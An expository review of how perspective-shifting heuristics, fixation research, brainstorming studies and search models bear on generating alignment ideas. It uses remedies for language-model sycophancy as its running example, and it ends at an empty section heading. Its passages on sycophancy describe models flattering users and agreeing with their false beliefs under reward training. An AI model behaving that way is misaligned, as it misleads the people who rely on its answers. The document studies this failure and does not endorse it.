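# Perspective-Shifting Heuristics and Idea Generation in Alignment Research

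## The question and how an answer could be measured

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. A perspective-shifting heuristic is an explicit, reusable instruction to describe or approach a problem differently, which may or may not help. Few experiments have directly tested whether such instructions lead people and AI systems to better alignment ideas.

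The remedy for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to flatter users and agree with their mistakes, depends on how one describes the problem. Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and then train the language model to earn a high predicted reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find that, under light training pressure, agreement with false beliefs grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. On this account, the reward is at fault, and the remedy is to penalize agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

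In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start instead from the observation that the same model often answers correctly when the user offers no opinion. They treat flattery as a mismatch between a model's answers to two versions of one question. They record the model's answer to a plain question, add a line in which the user favours a wrong option, and train the model to keep its original answer. This method doesn't require anyone to write an ideal response or fix a reward.

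Other researchers have since questioned both descriptions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured flattery at each training stage of three open models, on three benchmarks. Before any training on human preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the flattery they showed after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. That suggests a third remedy, curating the earlier training data. The matter is not settled, though. An early finding of flattery in models without preference training, cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

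The consistency remedy also has limits. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models they had first trained to flatter. Two versions of the method raised the rate of flattery by an average of 10.0 and 18.8 percentage points, because the models were trained on their own flattering answers. In a comparison of Llama models, several consistency methods together raised flattery by 19.8 points in the base versions but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned ones. The new description gave researchers a useful idea, but they had to test it to learn where it worked.

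### Why alignment ideas are hard to grade

Some research tasks have clear criteria of success, such as writing a valid proof or a program that passes its tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call these tasks crisp and contrast them with fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. They argue that alignment has an unusually large share of fuzzy tasks. To make a model more capable, a team can train it, run a benchmark and adjust. But the team cannot release a potentially dangerous model to find out whether it will do harm. It has to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity and trials on weaker models, and then judge what the proxies imply. If that judgement is wrong, the team may discover the error only after release. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment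 Research* (2026) concludes that a safety result should stay provisional until other teams have tried hard to break it.

Some alignment research can be scored quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures, including sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. They assigned each one to automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. Each proposed method was used to train a small model for about thirty minutes and then scored. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures have no such benchmark. Evidence about heuristics will therefore accumulate fastest on problems already described well enough to measure, where a new description probably matters least.

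### Four kinds of heuristic

A perspective-shifting heuristic is meant to change a problem's representation, which is the way the problem is described or encoded. The representation determines which solutions look close to each other. People often stay near a familiar or recently seen solution when better ones are available. Psychologists call this fixation, and a new representation might reduce it. These heuristics fall into four kinds, and flattery can illustrate all four.

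One can redescribe the parts without their usual function. For example, a user's opinion is normally something to respond to in a conversation, but it can also be described as a string of text that should not affect the answer to a factual question. Irpan and colleagues treat it in roughly this way.

One can also reverse or question an assumption. Yang and colleagues note that many papers blamed preference training for flattery without testing the earlier stages, so they tested those stages.

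Taking another agent's viewpoint means asking what the problem looks like to a user, an attacker, a rater or the model itself. For example, a rater who compares two fluent answers on an unfamiliar subject, with no time to look anything up, has little to go on except which one sounds right. From the rater's viewpoint, an obvious idea is to give raters better ways to check facts.

The last kind borrows an idea from another field by analogy. The familiar case is called the source, and the problem that receives the idea is called the target. Irpan and colleagues trace their method partly to computer vision, where researchers train networks to respond the same way to an image and a rotated copy of it. Here the rotated image is the source, and the question with an opinion attached is the target.

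The kinds overlap, since consistency training is an example of two. Examples like these are also easy to find in hindsight. The presence of a changed description in a successful paper is no evidence that an instruction to change the description would have produced the paper.

A longer list, in a post on ICLR Blogposts, a site for posts about machine-learning research, gives twenty heuristics for finding research ideas. They include challenging core assumptions, altering the components of a conceptual framework and transferring concepts by analogy, though none involves taking another agent's viewpoint. Many of the rest, such as assembling new datasets or running simulations, are sound research advice but do not shift perspective in the sense used here. Thirteen researchers from several disciplines rated the list, and 55% of their ratings were "very useful". The ratings show that working researchers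 recognise these heuristics, but not that following them improves anyone's ideas.

### Generating, selecting and carrying out ideas

Researchers use a heuristic to generate ideas, then select a few and carry them out. A gain at one stage can be lost at the next, so five outcomes need to be measured separately.

- The number of ideas, which creativity researchers call fluency.
- Idea diversity, or how different the ideas in a set are from each other. Low diversity may be a sign of premature convergence, in which a person, group or set of AI agents settles on few approaches before giving the alternatives a fair trial.
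- Novelty, or how far an idea lies from what already exists. Ten ideas copied from ten unrelated old papers are diverse without being novel, while ten variations on one unheard-of idea are novel without being diverse.
- The quality of the best idea.
- Results once somebody has carried the ideas out.

Standard tests of creative thinking mostly cover the first three (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024, *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*). Research depends more on the last two. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, observe that most organisations looking for an innovation would prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 merely good ones. In their model, the quality of a group's final idea depends on how many ideas it has, the average and spread of their quality, and how well the group can tell good ideas from bad.

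An example with invented numbers shows how a reframing instruction can lower the average quality of ideas while raising the quality of the best one. Suppose a plain request yields thirty ideas with an average quality of 5 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 1, while a reframing instruction yields thirty ideas with an average of 4.5 and an SD of 2. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of thirty ideas lies about 2.04 SD above the average. The best idea then scores about 7.0 under the plain request and 8.6 under the reframing instruction.

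The group still has to find that best idea. Let *r* be the correlation between the group's judgements and true quality, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect judgement. If the judgements also follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the idea it picks is

average + *r* × 2.04 × SD.

When *r* is 0, the group gets only the average, and the reframing instruction makes the result worse. The two instructions break even at an *r* of about 0.25, and above that the reframing instruction does better because its ideas vary more. Girotra and colleagues compared groups that talked throughout with groups whose members first worked alone. The groups whose members first worked alone produced about three times as many ideas in the same time and selected among them better, but both kinds of group were weak judges of their own ideas. Their task was inventing new products. Alignment researchers may wait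 a long time for a reliable grade, so they could well find it harder to choose.

Expert judgement before the work is done can also mislead. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out ideas written by either other experts or a language model. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more after execution than those for the human ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the model's ideas scored 6.00 for effectiveness before execution, compared with 4.83 for the human ideas. After execution, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, though this gap was not statistically significant when the analysis treated each idea as one case.

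The clearest alignment example comes from the automated researchers of Chen and colleagues. In one variation, an agent could train a model only if an AI judge found its proposed method surprising enough. For sycophancy, this filter raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 out of 100, and the benchmark score also rose. But in a separate audit, where another AI system held conversations designed to draw out flattery, the method found with the filter did worse than the one found without it and barely better than no training. For power seeking, the same filter left the benchmark score about the same and greatly improved the audit result. Two cases are too few to show which pattern is more common, but a study that measured only novelty would have reported success in both.

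### Effect sizes, control groups and publication bias

Experiments on creativity use different scales, so researchers convert their results to effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average scores of a treated and an untreated group, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. Haase, Hanel and Gronau pooled 332 effect sizes in *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults* and found an average of 0.53 SD. This means that about 70% of the people who received some treatment were more creative than the average person who did not. The share would be 50% with no effect and about 62% with an effect of 0.30 SD.

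These averages are probably too high because positive results are published more often than negative ones. Sio and Lortie-Forgues collected 169 studies of creativity training, 48 of them unpublished, and also found an average of 0.53 SD. After they corrected for publication bias, the estimate fell to between 0.29 and 0.32 SD.

Small studies make the bias worse, and the average study in an earlier review of the same field had about 60 participants. With 30 people in each group, a difference must reach roughly 0.52 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.30 SD, every study of that size that finds a significant benefit overstates the effect by at least 70%, and those studies are the most likely to be published in journals.

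The choice of comparison group matters as much. A typical study compares trained people with untrained people, but the trained group also got attention, practice and a hint about what the experimenter hoped to see. An active control group spends the same time on a comparable activity that lacks only the part being tested. For a reframing instruction, a fair control might give people the same number of minutes and a plain request to keep listing ideas. For a language model, it might allow the same number of attempts and use a prompt of similar length. Without such a control, researchers can mistake a benefit of extra effort for a benefit of the heuristic.

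### From laboratory puzzles to alignment research

Most of the evidence comes from people and tasks very different from those in alignment research. Applying it can require up to three inferences: from laboratory puzzles to open research, from students to experts, and from people to AI systems.

A laboratory puzzle takes minutes, and the experimenter usually knows the answer. In open research nobody knows the answer, and the question itself may be the wrong one. Girotra and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that laboratory findings against group brainstorming may reflect the simple problems used. A controlled experiment on puzzles can establish that an instruction changes the ideas people produce, but showing that the change matters in research requires following real research ideas through to their results.

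Heuristics that help students may help experts less, or more. Experts already know more approaches, so a reminder to look for others may add little, but they may also be more attached to the habits of their field and so have more to gain. *Boosting Scientific Creativity Among Researchers* (2024) reviews whether creativity training can be used in scientific disciplines. Only trials with working researchers can show whether results from students hold for experts. Surveys, such as the one with thirteen raters, and researchers' accounts of their own methods help to decide which heuristics to test.

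The least secure inference is from people to AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. They also expect AI outputs to be more alike than those of separate people, since copies of a model share their weights and training data. AI systems also differ from people in how they judge work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews of papers focus less on novelty than expert reviews do. A finding about people is therefore only a hypothesis about a language model, though it is easy to test because an experimenter can run the same prompt hundreds of times with and without the heuristic. The result of such a test would likewise be only a hypothesis about people.

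For questions about AI systems, experiments like that of Chen and colleagues don't need any of the three inferences, because the agents work on alignment problems and carry out their own ideas. They do require generalizing from failures that have benchmarks to failures that don't. The filter in that study was also a demand for surprising methods, not an instruction to see the problem differently. A direct test would give that instruction to one group of researchers or agents and a plain request of equal length to another. Judges would select from both groups' ideas without knowing which group produced them, and the finished work would be scored on an audit that neither group had seen.

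## How people and groups get stuck on early ideas

Psychologists have studied fixation since the 1920s, mostly with short puzzles and design tasks. In these experiments, people repeat a method that worked before, overlook an unusual use for a familiar object, or copy parts of an example. The participants were students, children, chess players and designers, not alignment researchers. The experiments show how a search for ideas can go wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens in alignment research.

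### Repeating a method that worked

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described the Einstellung effect, or mental set, which is the tendency to keep using a familiar method when a better one is available. Luchins asked people to measure out water with three unmarked jars. In one problem, which Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* works through, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it into the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

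127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

After several problems of this type, participants had to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The long method still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 = 20 is much simpler. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that over 80% of participants missed the short method. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed it. In a control group without the earlier practice, only 5% failed.

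The failures on that last problem are the stronger evidence. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that a practised person can run through the long method in a few seconds and might lose time looking for a shorter one. Sticking with the long method can therefore be sensible while it still works, but that doesn't explain why people gave up on an easy problem and called it impossible.

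*Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested Luchins's belief that the amount of practice made no difference after the first problem. In the study, 81 students solved between 0 and 40 practice problems before the critical ones.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first two critical problems | Solved the problem that only the short method fits |
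|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single practice problem made most students miss the short method. But Luchins's more striking result was that students failed the last problem, and a majority did so only after 40 practice problems. The practice groups averaged 12 members, so the individual percentages are imprecise. The broader effect has also appeared in other tasks. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, found that people solved anagrams less well when three of the letters already spelled a word.

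An alignment team that has fixed several failures by adjusting a reward could, out of habit, try the same fix on the next failure. As with the jars, the team would have trouble noticing the habit as long as the adjustment more or less worked.

### Overlooking another use for a familiar object

The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to attach the candle to a wall so that it could burn. The preferred solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People given the tacks inside the box found this solution less often and more slowly than people given the box and tacks separately. Seeing the box used as a container made it harder to think of it as a shelf, an obstacle Duncker called functional fixedness.

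German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, adapted the problem for children, who had to help a toy bear reach a high shelf. The solution was to turn a box upside down and build a tower of bricks on it. In a follow-up with 100 children, 89% of seven-year-olds used the box when it started out empty, but only 18% did when it started out holding the other objects. Five-year-olds did about equally well in both conditions (65% and 64%), and much better than the seven-year-olds when the box started out full. German and Defeyter think that young children accept any deliberate use of an object as its function, which would mean that functional fixedness develops as children learn what objects are for.

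Functional fixedness may matter less on hard problems. Munoz Rubke (2018) found that it made people get stuck on simple mechanical puzzles but played no part in harder ones. Alignment problems are difficult for many reasons, so even a researcher who sees every possible use of a tool may lack a solution.

### Copying features of an example

In 1991 the engineer David Jansson and the psychologist Steven Smith showed that examples can restrict designers too. They gave designers four problems, and half of the designers also saw a picture of an example design before they started. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) recounts that these designers reproduced the example's features more often than the others did, even when the features were flawed. Experienced designers did so as well. Smith and other colleagues later found the same tendency when people invented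 toys and imaginary creatures.

Perttula and Liikkanen compare two explanations for why people who see examples cover fewer kinds of solution. People may copy an example without realising it, or the example may use up an obvious idea that they would have had anyway. Suppose someone would normally think of eight kinds of solution, three of them obvious. If the experimenter shows those three in advance and does not count repeats, the person can add only five, although nothing has gone wrong in their thinking. In earlier work, Perttula and Liikkanen tested this by giving one group examples at the start and another group the same examples after twenty minutes. The group that saw them at the start covered fewer kinds of solution. This fits the second explanation but does not rule out copying, because participants also produced ideas of the same kinds as the examples.

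Some copying is also deliberate and useful. Designers often split a complex problem into parts, reuse known solutions for most of them and work on the rest. A researcher does the same when borrowing a standard training method to test a new source of data.

Examples can even make ideas more original. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but that those ideas were more novel. Both can be true because ideas can be novel without being diverse. For example, one designer might sketch six familiar bicycle racks for a car, two each for the roof, boot and tow bar. Another might first see an unusual rack that attaches with suction cups, then sketch six variations of it. The second designer's ideas cover one category instead of three, but they are rarer.

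The benefits to novelty and quality were greater when people saw fewer and less common examples, and a single uncommon example helped most. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example encourages people to search one remote area deeply instead of moving between areas. Similarly, Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) found in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* that people gave more original solutions after seeing an example that added an unexpected attribute to the object than after seeing one that kept the object's usual definition.

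These gains may not all come from participants' own inventions. If judges count an idea as novel because few other participants had it, a feature copied from a rare example will score well. Sio and colleagues also found that designs which copied more from the examples tended to be better, as one would expect if the examples were good. Perttula and Liikkanen recommend showing two or more different examples to avoid fixation. This conflicts with the meta-analysis less than it seems to, because several different examples may help people who want variety, while one unusual example may help people who want depth.

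Whether alignment researchers read or think first could therefore matter. A researcher who lists possible remedies for a failure before reading the published ones keeps a record of ideas that the reading might have displaced. Once the list is written, reading about one method from an unfamiliar literature may be more useful than reading about ten variations on the usual approach. Nobody appears to have tested this routine on alignment problems.

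### Whether expertise protects people

In 2010, the management scholar Erik Dane used the term cognitive entrenchment for a possible drawback of expertise. As people learn a field, their understanding of it can become so stable that they struggle to adapt. His argument was theoretical, not experimental. He also proposed that experts can stay flexible if they work in changing conditions or pay attention to matters outside their field.

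Some experiments seem to confirm that expertise can hinder people. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices when researchers changed the deep structure of the game. Waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word puzzle whose clues suggested misleading baseball terms. But Bilalić and colleagues object that each study tested experts outside the activity they had mastered, since serving drinks, for example, does not make anyone an expert in judging angles.

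Bilalić and colleagues asked chess players to find the shortest win in a position with two solutions. One was smothered mate, a five-move sequence that chess players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. All the Grand Masters found the shorter win, compared with 50% of International Masters, 18% of Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, who rank lowest of the four. When the experimenters moved one piece so that smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the three-move win found it. To measure how much the familiar solution had hurt performance, they gave weaker players only the altered position. The experts had done only as well on the original position as players about three standard deviations below them did on the altered one.

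Chess experts also underestimated the effect. Twelve who saw both solutions predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that expertise protected players less from fixating on a familiar move. In a position where the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 of 17 experts chose it, as did 8 of 17 novices, though the experts still chose better moves overall. Together, the two studies suggest that expertise helps, but that a player may need an exceptional amount of it to escape a familiar solution reliably.

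This protection may not extend to open research. The chess experts already knew the pattern behind the better solution, as their success in the altered position showed. In alignment, there may be nobody who already knows the better approach. Designers may be a closer comparison. Perttula and Liikkanen review a series of experiments in which designers copied examples only when the examples used principles from the designers' own specialism.

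The evidence on scientists comes mostly from history. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould re-examined the work of Paul Broca, a nineteenth-century neurologist who believed that brain size determined intelligence. Broca corrected for body size when French brains turned out smaller than German ones, but not when women's brains turned out smaller than men's. Bilalić (2010) connects the Einstellung effect to such cases and to a finding that political experts kept their theories after events had contradicted them. The connection is plausible, but defending a conclusion against evidence differs from failing to think of an alternative.

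### Why people cannot simply avoid a familiar idea

A warning can help people notice a better method. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind" before the critical jar problems, more than half found the short method, though many still missed it, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Luchins later tried using real jars and water, with little success, and found that time pressure made people stick to the long method more.

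Eye tracking helps explain why people can fail to look past their first idea even when they sincerely try. In a 2007 experiment that Scientific American describes, five expert chess players looked for the shortest win while an infrared camera followed their gaze. They found smothered mate, said they were looking for something faster, and after an average of 37 seconds concluded that nothing faster existed. But their eyes had stayed on the squares that mattered for smothered mate. The players believed they were following the instruction and had no way of noticing that they weren't.

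People also sometimes copy from examples without noticing, believing that an idea they have seen is their own. They can't deliberately leave out a feature if they don't recognise where it came from. When Smith and colleagues asked people to make their creatures very different from the examples, they still copied. Prompting people to keep track of where their ideas came from was more successful at reducing copying in other experiments. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest that keeping the examples in view may help for the same reason, since people can then check new ideas against them.

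More motivation may not be enough either. In five experiments, Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues (2025) offered people money for discovering the rule that sorted items into categories (*Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*). The rewards had no effect on whether people found the rule. This is only indirect evidence about fixation, because the participants were learning a new rule, not escaping an old one.

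People looked for other solutions when the familiar one stopped working. In Crooks and McNeil's study, 24 of the 81 students used the short jar method on both of the first two critical problems. After one problem that the long method could not solve, 44 of the 81 used the short method on both of the next two. Sheridan and Reingold found that every expert avoided the familiar chess move when it was a blunder, and that the experts gradually looked away from the part of the board relevant to that move.

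Alignment researchers often lack such a clear failure. When a method fails a benchmark, they may start looking for another within days, but on the fuzzy problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe, a mediocre method may look acceptable for years. Researchers can use a perspective-shifting heuristic to rule out the familiar solution. For example, a team could ask how it would reduce flattery without changing the reward. This constraint is more specific than a request to be original, and anyone can check whether the resulting ideas satisfy it.

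### Brainstorming in groups

The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming in the 1950s on the idea that people can help each other get past their early ideas because each brings different habits. Members of a group call out as many ideas as they can, hold back criticism and build on each other's suggestions. To test whether talking helps, researchers compare a group that meets with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone. The experimenter pools the nominal group's ideas and counts duplicates once. Without this control, a group of four would look productive merely because it has four members.

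Nominal groups, whose members work alone and then pool their ideas, usually produce more ideas than groups that talk together. In 1987 the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe tested three possible reasons. Group members might leave the work to others, fear criticism, or lose ideas while waiting to speak (production blocking). In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms, and lights showed some of them when another person was talking. Those who had to wait for a turn, even if they could not hear the others, produced about half as many ideas as those who could speak at any time. Waiting therefore accounted for most of the difference between the two kinds of group.

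A 1991 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas confirmed that interacting groups produce fewer ideas than nominal ones. The loss was larger in bigger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them down. The smaller loss with writing supports production blocking as an explanation, because people who write don't have to wait their turn. The larger loss with an experimenter present suggests that fear of judgement also plays some part.

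Conformity can reduce variety even when nobody has to wait to speak. People in a meeting may copy from the first suggestion they hear, as designers copy from a picture, and a senior member's suggestion could influence them even more. If everyone writes down ideas before the discussion, each person's starting point is kept. Girotra and colleagues found this arrangement better for both producing and selecting ideas.

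Brainstorming experiments are a limited guide to alignment research because they typically last less than an hour and use problems that need no special knowledge, whereas an alignment team may work together for months. Over that time, waiting to speak probably matters little, and shared reading and early agreement on an approach may matter much more. Discussion also has benefits that a count of ideas leaves out, such as exposing a flaw that the person who proposed an idea had missed. The evidence supports working alone before a meeting, but not skipping the meeting. Whole fields can also converge on the same ideas, for reasons that include funding, publication and conversation.

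### The case for committing early

A familiar method saves time and is usually good enough. A researcher who reconsidered every choice of model, dataset and statistical test would finish very little. New approaches also tend to perform badly until someone refines them, so a team that drops each one after its first poor result will learn little about any of them. A few researchers kept working on neural networks for decades while much of the field preferred other methods, and today's language models grew out of that work. But such stories are a biased sample, because few people record the decades that others spent on ideas that failed.

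Experiments give firmer support for continuing to work on a problem after the first ideas run out. Perttula and Liikkanen report that as a session went on, designers produced fewer ideas and fewer new kinds of idea, but the ideas became more novel. Studies of simpler tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a household object, show much the same pattern, called the serial order effect. People start with the ideas that come to mind most easily and reach less obvious ones only after using those up. They also tend to give up too soon. In experiments published in 2015, Brian Lucas and Loran Nordgren found that people underestimated how many ideas they would have if they kept going.

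Persisting with a problem is different from persisting with one solution to it. In the chess study by Bilalić and colleagues, players who found the shorter win searched for about as long as players who missed it, typically seven to ten seconds. Extra time helps little if players keep looking at the same squares. The serial order effect appears when people have to keep producing new ideas, which forces them to move on from the obvious ones.

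Deep knowledge of an approach can also make it easier to leave. The strongest chess players saw smothered mate first, like everyone else, but they knew enough other patterns to find a better solution within seconds. By the same reasoning, an alignment researcher who has spent years on reward models may be the first to see a failure that no change to the reward will fix. They may be more likely to then try something else if they stated in advance which result would count as a failure.

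## Why describing a problem differently can uncover better ideas

Someone who can no longer improve an idea may have found the best one available, or may only have run out of better ideas that look similar to it. Lu Hong and Scott Page built a mathematical model of search that shows this difference clearly. The model is abstract, and nobody appears to have fitted it to data from alignment research, but it gives precise conditions under which a new description helps.

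### Perspectives, heuristics and dead ends

In *Problem solving by heterogeneous agents*, Hong and Page (2001) give each problem solver a perspective, which is a representation of the possible solutions, and a heuristic, which is a rule for moving from one solution to others worth checking. "Heuristic" has a narrower meaning here than in "perspective-shifting heuristic", which is an instruction to change the perspective itself.

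In *The Imperative of Complexity*, Page (2018) illustrates perspectives and heuristics with the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The natural perspective is to represent each route as an ordered list of cities. A heuristic then changes the list, for example by swapping two cities.

The perspective matters because it determines "what is next to what" (Page, 2007, *Making the Difference*). A cook whose squash soup tastes bland reaches for the cumin, notices the curry powder beside it and uses that instead. If the cook had arranged the spices by colour, the soup might have ended up with cinnamon.

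In the model, a solver moves to a new solution only if it is better than the current one, so the solver stops at a local optimum, where the heuristic suggests nothing better. People with different perspectives can have different local optima. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, point out that a group can get stuck only at a solution that is a local optimum for every member, however the members take turns.

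If a researcher thinks of remedies for flattery as changes to the reward, the nearest alternative to one penalty is a slightly larger one. Thinking of them as ways to make answers consistent brings the researcher close to the method of Irpan and colleagues. But new vocabulary alone achieves nothing. Hong and Page showed that two solvers with different perspectives and heuristics can still behave identically if both end up checking the same solutions.

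### A worked example

Suppose eight ideas, *a* to *h*, have the values 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 9, 7 and 1, and sit in a ring in that order. A searcher moves to the better of the current idea's two neighbours if it is worth more than the current idea, and otherwise stops. A searcher who starts at *a* moves to *b*, which is worth 5, and stops there because its neighbours are worth only 3 and 4. A searcher who starts at *d* moves through *e* to *f*, the best idea.

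The same ideas can also be arranged in a ring in the order *a, c, e, g, b, f, d, h*. Here *b* sits beside *f*, so *b* is no longer a dead end. This ring has a new dead end at *g*, but *g* sits beside *f* in the original ring. A searcher who switches orders whenever they get stuck will always reach *f*.

| Order of the ring | Stopping points | Average value reached from all eight starts |
|---|---|---|
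| *a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h* | *b* and *f* | 7.5 |
| *a, c, e, g, b, f, d, h* | *g* and *f* | 7.75 |
| Alternating between these two | *f* | 9 |
| *f, h, g, d, e, a, b, c* | *f*, *g*, *e* and *b* | 7.25 |

The order in the last row separates the good ideas from each other, which creates four stopping points. It also doesn't help a searcher stuck at *b* in the original ring, because *b* is a dead end in both orders.

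Three of the seven other ideas are better than *b*. If the searcher shuffles the ring at random, the chance that at least one of them lands next to *b* is 71%. For a searcher stuck at *g*, only *f* is better, so the chance is 29%. The better the current idea, the less likely an arbitrary change of description is to lead to a better one.

A random shuffle also has no advantage over testing two ideas picked at random, because the searcher's new neighbours are two random ideas. To do better than chance, a description has to place good ideas near each other. Page makes a similar point about fuel efficiency, where an engineer who thinks about the weight of a car's parts will probably find good ideas, while one who thinks about their colour probably won't. Ranking the eight ideas by value would leave *f* as the only stopping point, but nobody could produce that ranking without already knowing the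 answer.

### Why variety improves the best idea

Even without a search, a varied set of ideas tends to have a better best member. Suppose a team has *N* ideas whose quality follows a bell curve, all with the same average and the same SD. Let *c* be the correlation in quality between any two of them. One can then split each idea's quality into a part that all the ideas share, with variance *c*, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − *c*. The best idea is the one with the largest part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every idea equally and averages out to zero over many such sets. The expected quality of the best idea is therefore

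average + √(1 − *c*) × *m* × SD,

where *m* is the figure for *N* independent ideas, such as 1.49 for nine. Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju (2009), in *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values*, prove the result with this same split.

The table gives the expected lead of the best idea over the average, in SD.

| Number of ideas | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
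| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.25 |

Nine ideas with a correlation of 0.75 are worth less than three independent ones, and even a hundred ideas with that correlation are worth less than nine independent ones. A team will therefore gain little by asking for more ideas of the same kind.

Ideas deliberately chosen to contrast with each other can do slightly better than independent ones. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) also covers negative correlations, where one idea tends to succeed when another fails. With nine ideas, the shared correlation cannot go below −1/8. At that limit, the lead of the best idea would rise from 1.49 to about 1.58 SD.

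It matters here whether ideas succeed and fail together, and this may have little to do with how similar they look. Nine adjustments to a reward will all fail if the reward isn't causing the problem. Two methods from different fields may look unrelated but fail together because both assume, for example, that a model reports its reasoning honestly. Measures of idea diversity that compare wording can miss such a shared assumption.

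The formula also holds the average fixed, but unfamiliar ideas may well be worse on average. Going from a correlation of 0.75 to independence adds 0.74 SD to the best of nine ideas, so the change does more harm than good if it lowers the average by more than that.

### How people find a new description

Hong and Page give each searcher a perspective at the outset, so they don't explain how anyone acquires a new one. Psychologists have studied this through insight problems, in which people typically get stuck and then suddenly see the solution. According to the representational change theory that Stellan Ohlsson proposed in 1992, people get stuck because their first representation of a problem does not bring the necessary knowledge to mind. In his account, they can recover by noticing information they had overlooked, interpreting part of the problem differently, or dropping a restriction they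 had imposed on themselves.

Günther Knoblich, Ohlsson and two colleagues tested the theory in 1999 by asking participants to correct false Roman numeral equations, made of matchsticks, by moving one stick. IV = III + III is easy, because moving the I to the other side of the V gives VI. III = III + III is harder, because the solution is to turn the plus sign into an equals sign, giving III = III = III, and people familiar with arithmetic expect to change the numbers and leave the signs alone. XI = III + III is also hard, because the X has to be taken apart to make a V, and readers see the X as a single symbol. The results matched the theory's predictions about which equations would be harder.

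The mutilated checkerboard problem shows how much work a new description can save. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a 64-square board after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Most people start by trying out arrangements. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon reported in 1990 that a computer program needed about 758,000 domino placements to show by exhaustive search that no arrangement works. One graduate student spent 18 hours on the problem without solving it. Describing the board by colour shortens the proof to a few lines. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

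Participants solved the problem sooner when the board drew attention to the two kinds of square, for example by labelling them "bread" and "butter". Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a representation much as they search for a solution, and need guidance in both searches. Noticing what stayed the same across failed attempts also helped. On the checkerboard, the two squares left over always have the same colour. An alignment team could likewise list the remedies that failed and ask what they had in common.

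Dropping a restriction isn't always enough to solve a problem. In one puzzle, people must connect nine dots in a square grid with four straight lines without lifting the pen, which requires drawing beyond its edge. When Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people in 1981 that they could draw outside the grid, most still failed. A new description of a problem may allow more possible solutions without showing people where to look among them.

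These puzzles also exaggerate the value of new descriptions, because anyone can check the answer within seconds, and alignment researchers can seldom check their ideas that quickly. Experiments on particular techniques address the separate question of whether explicitly telling people to reframe a problem helps them.

### The dispute over diversity and ability

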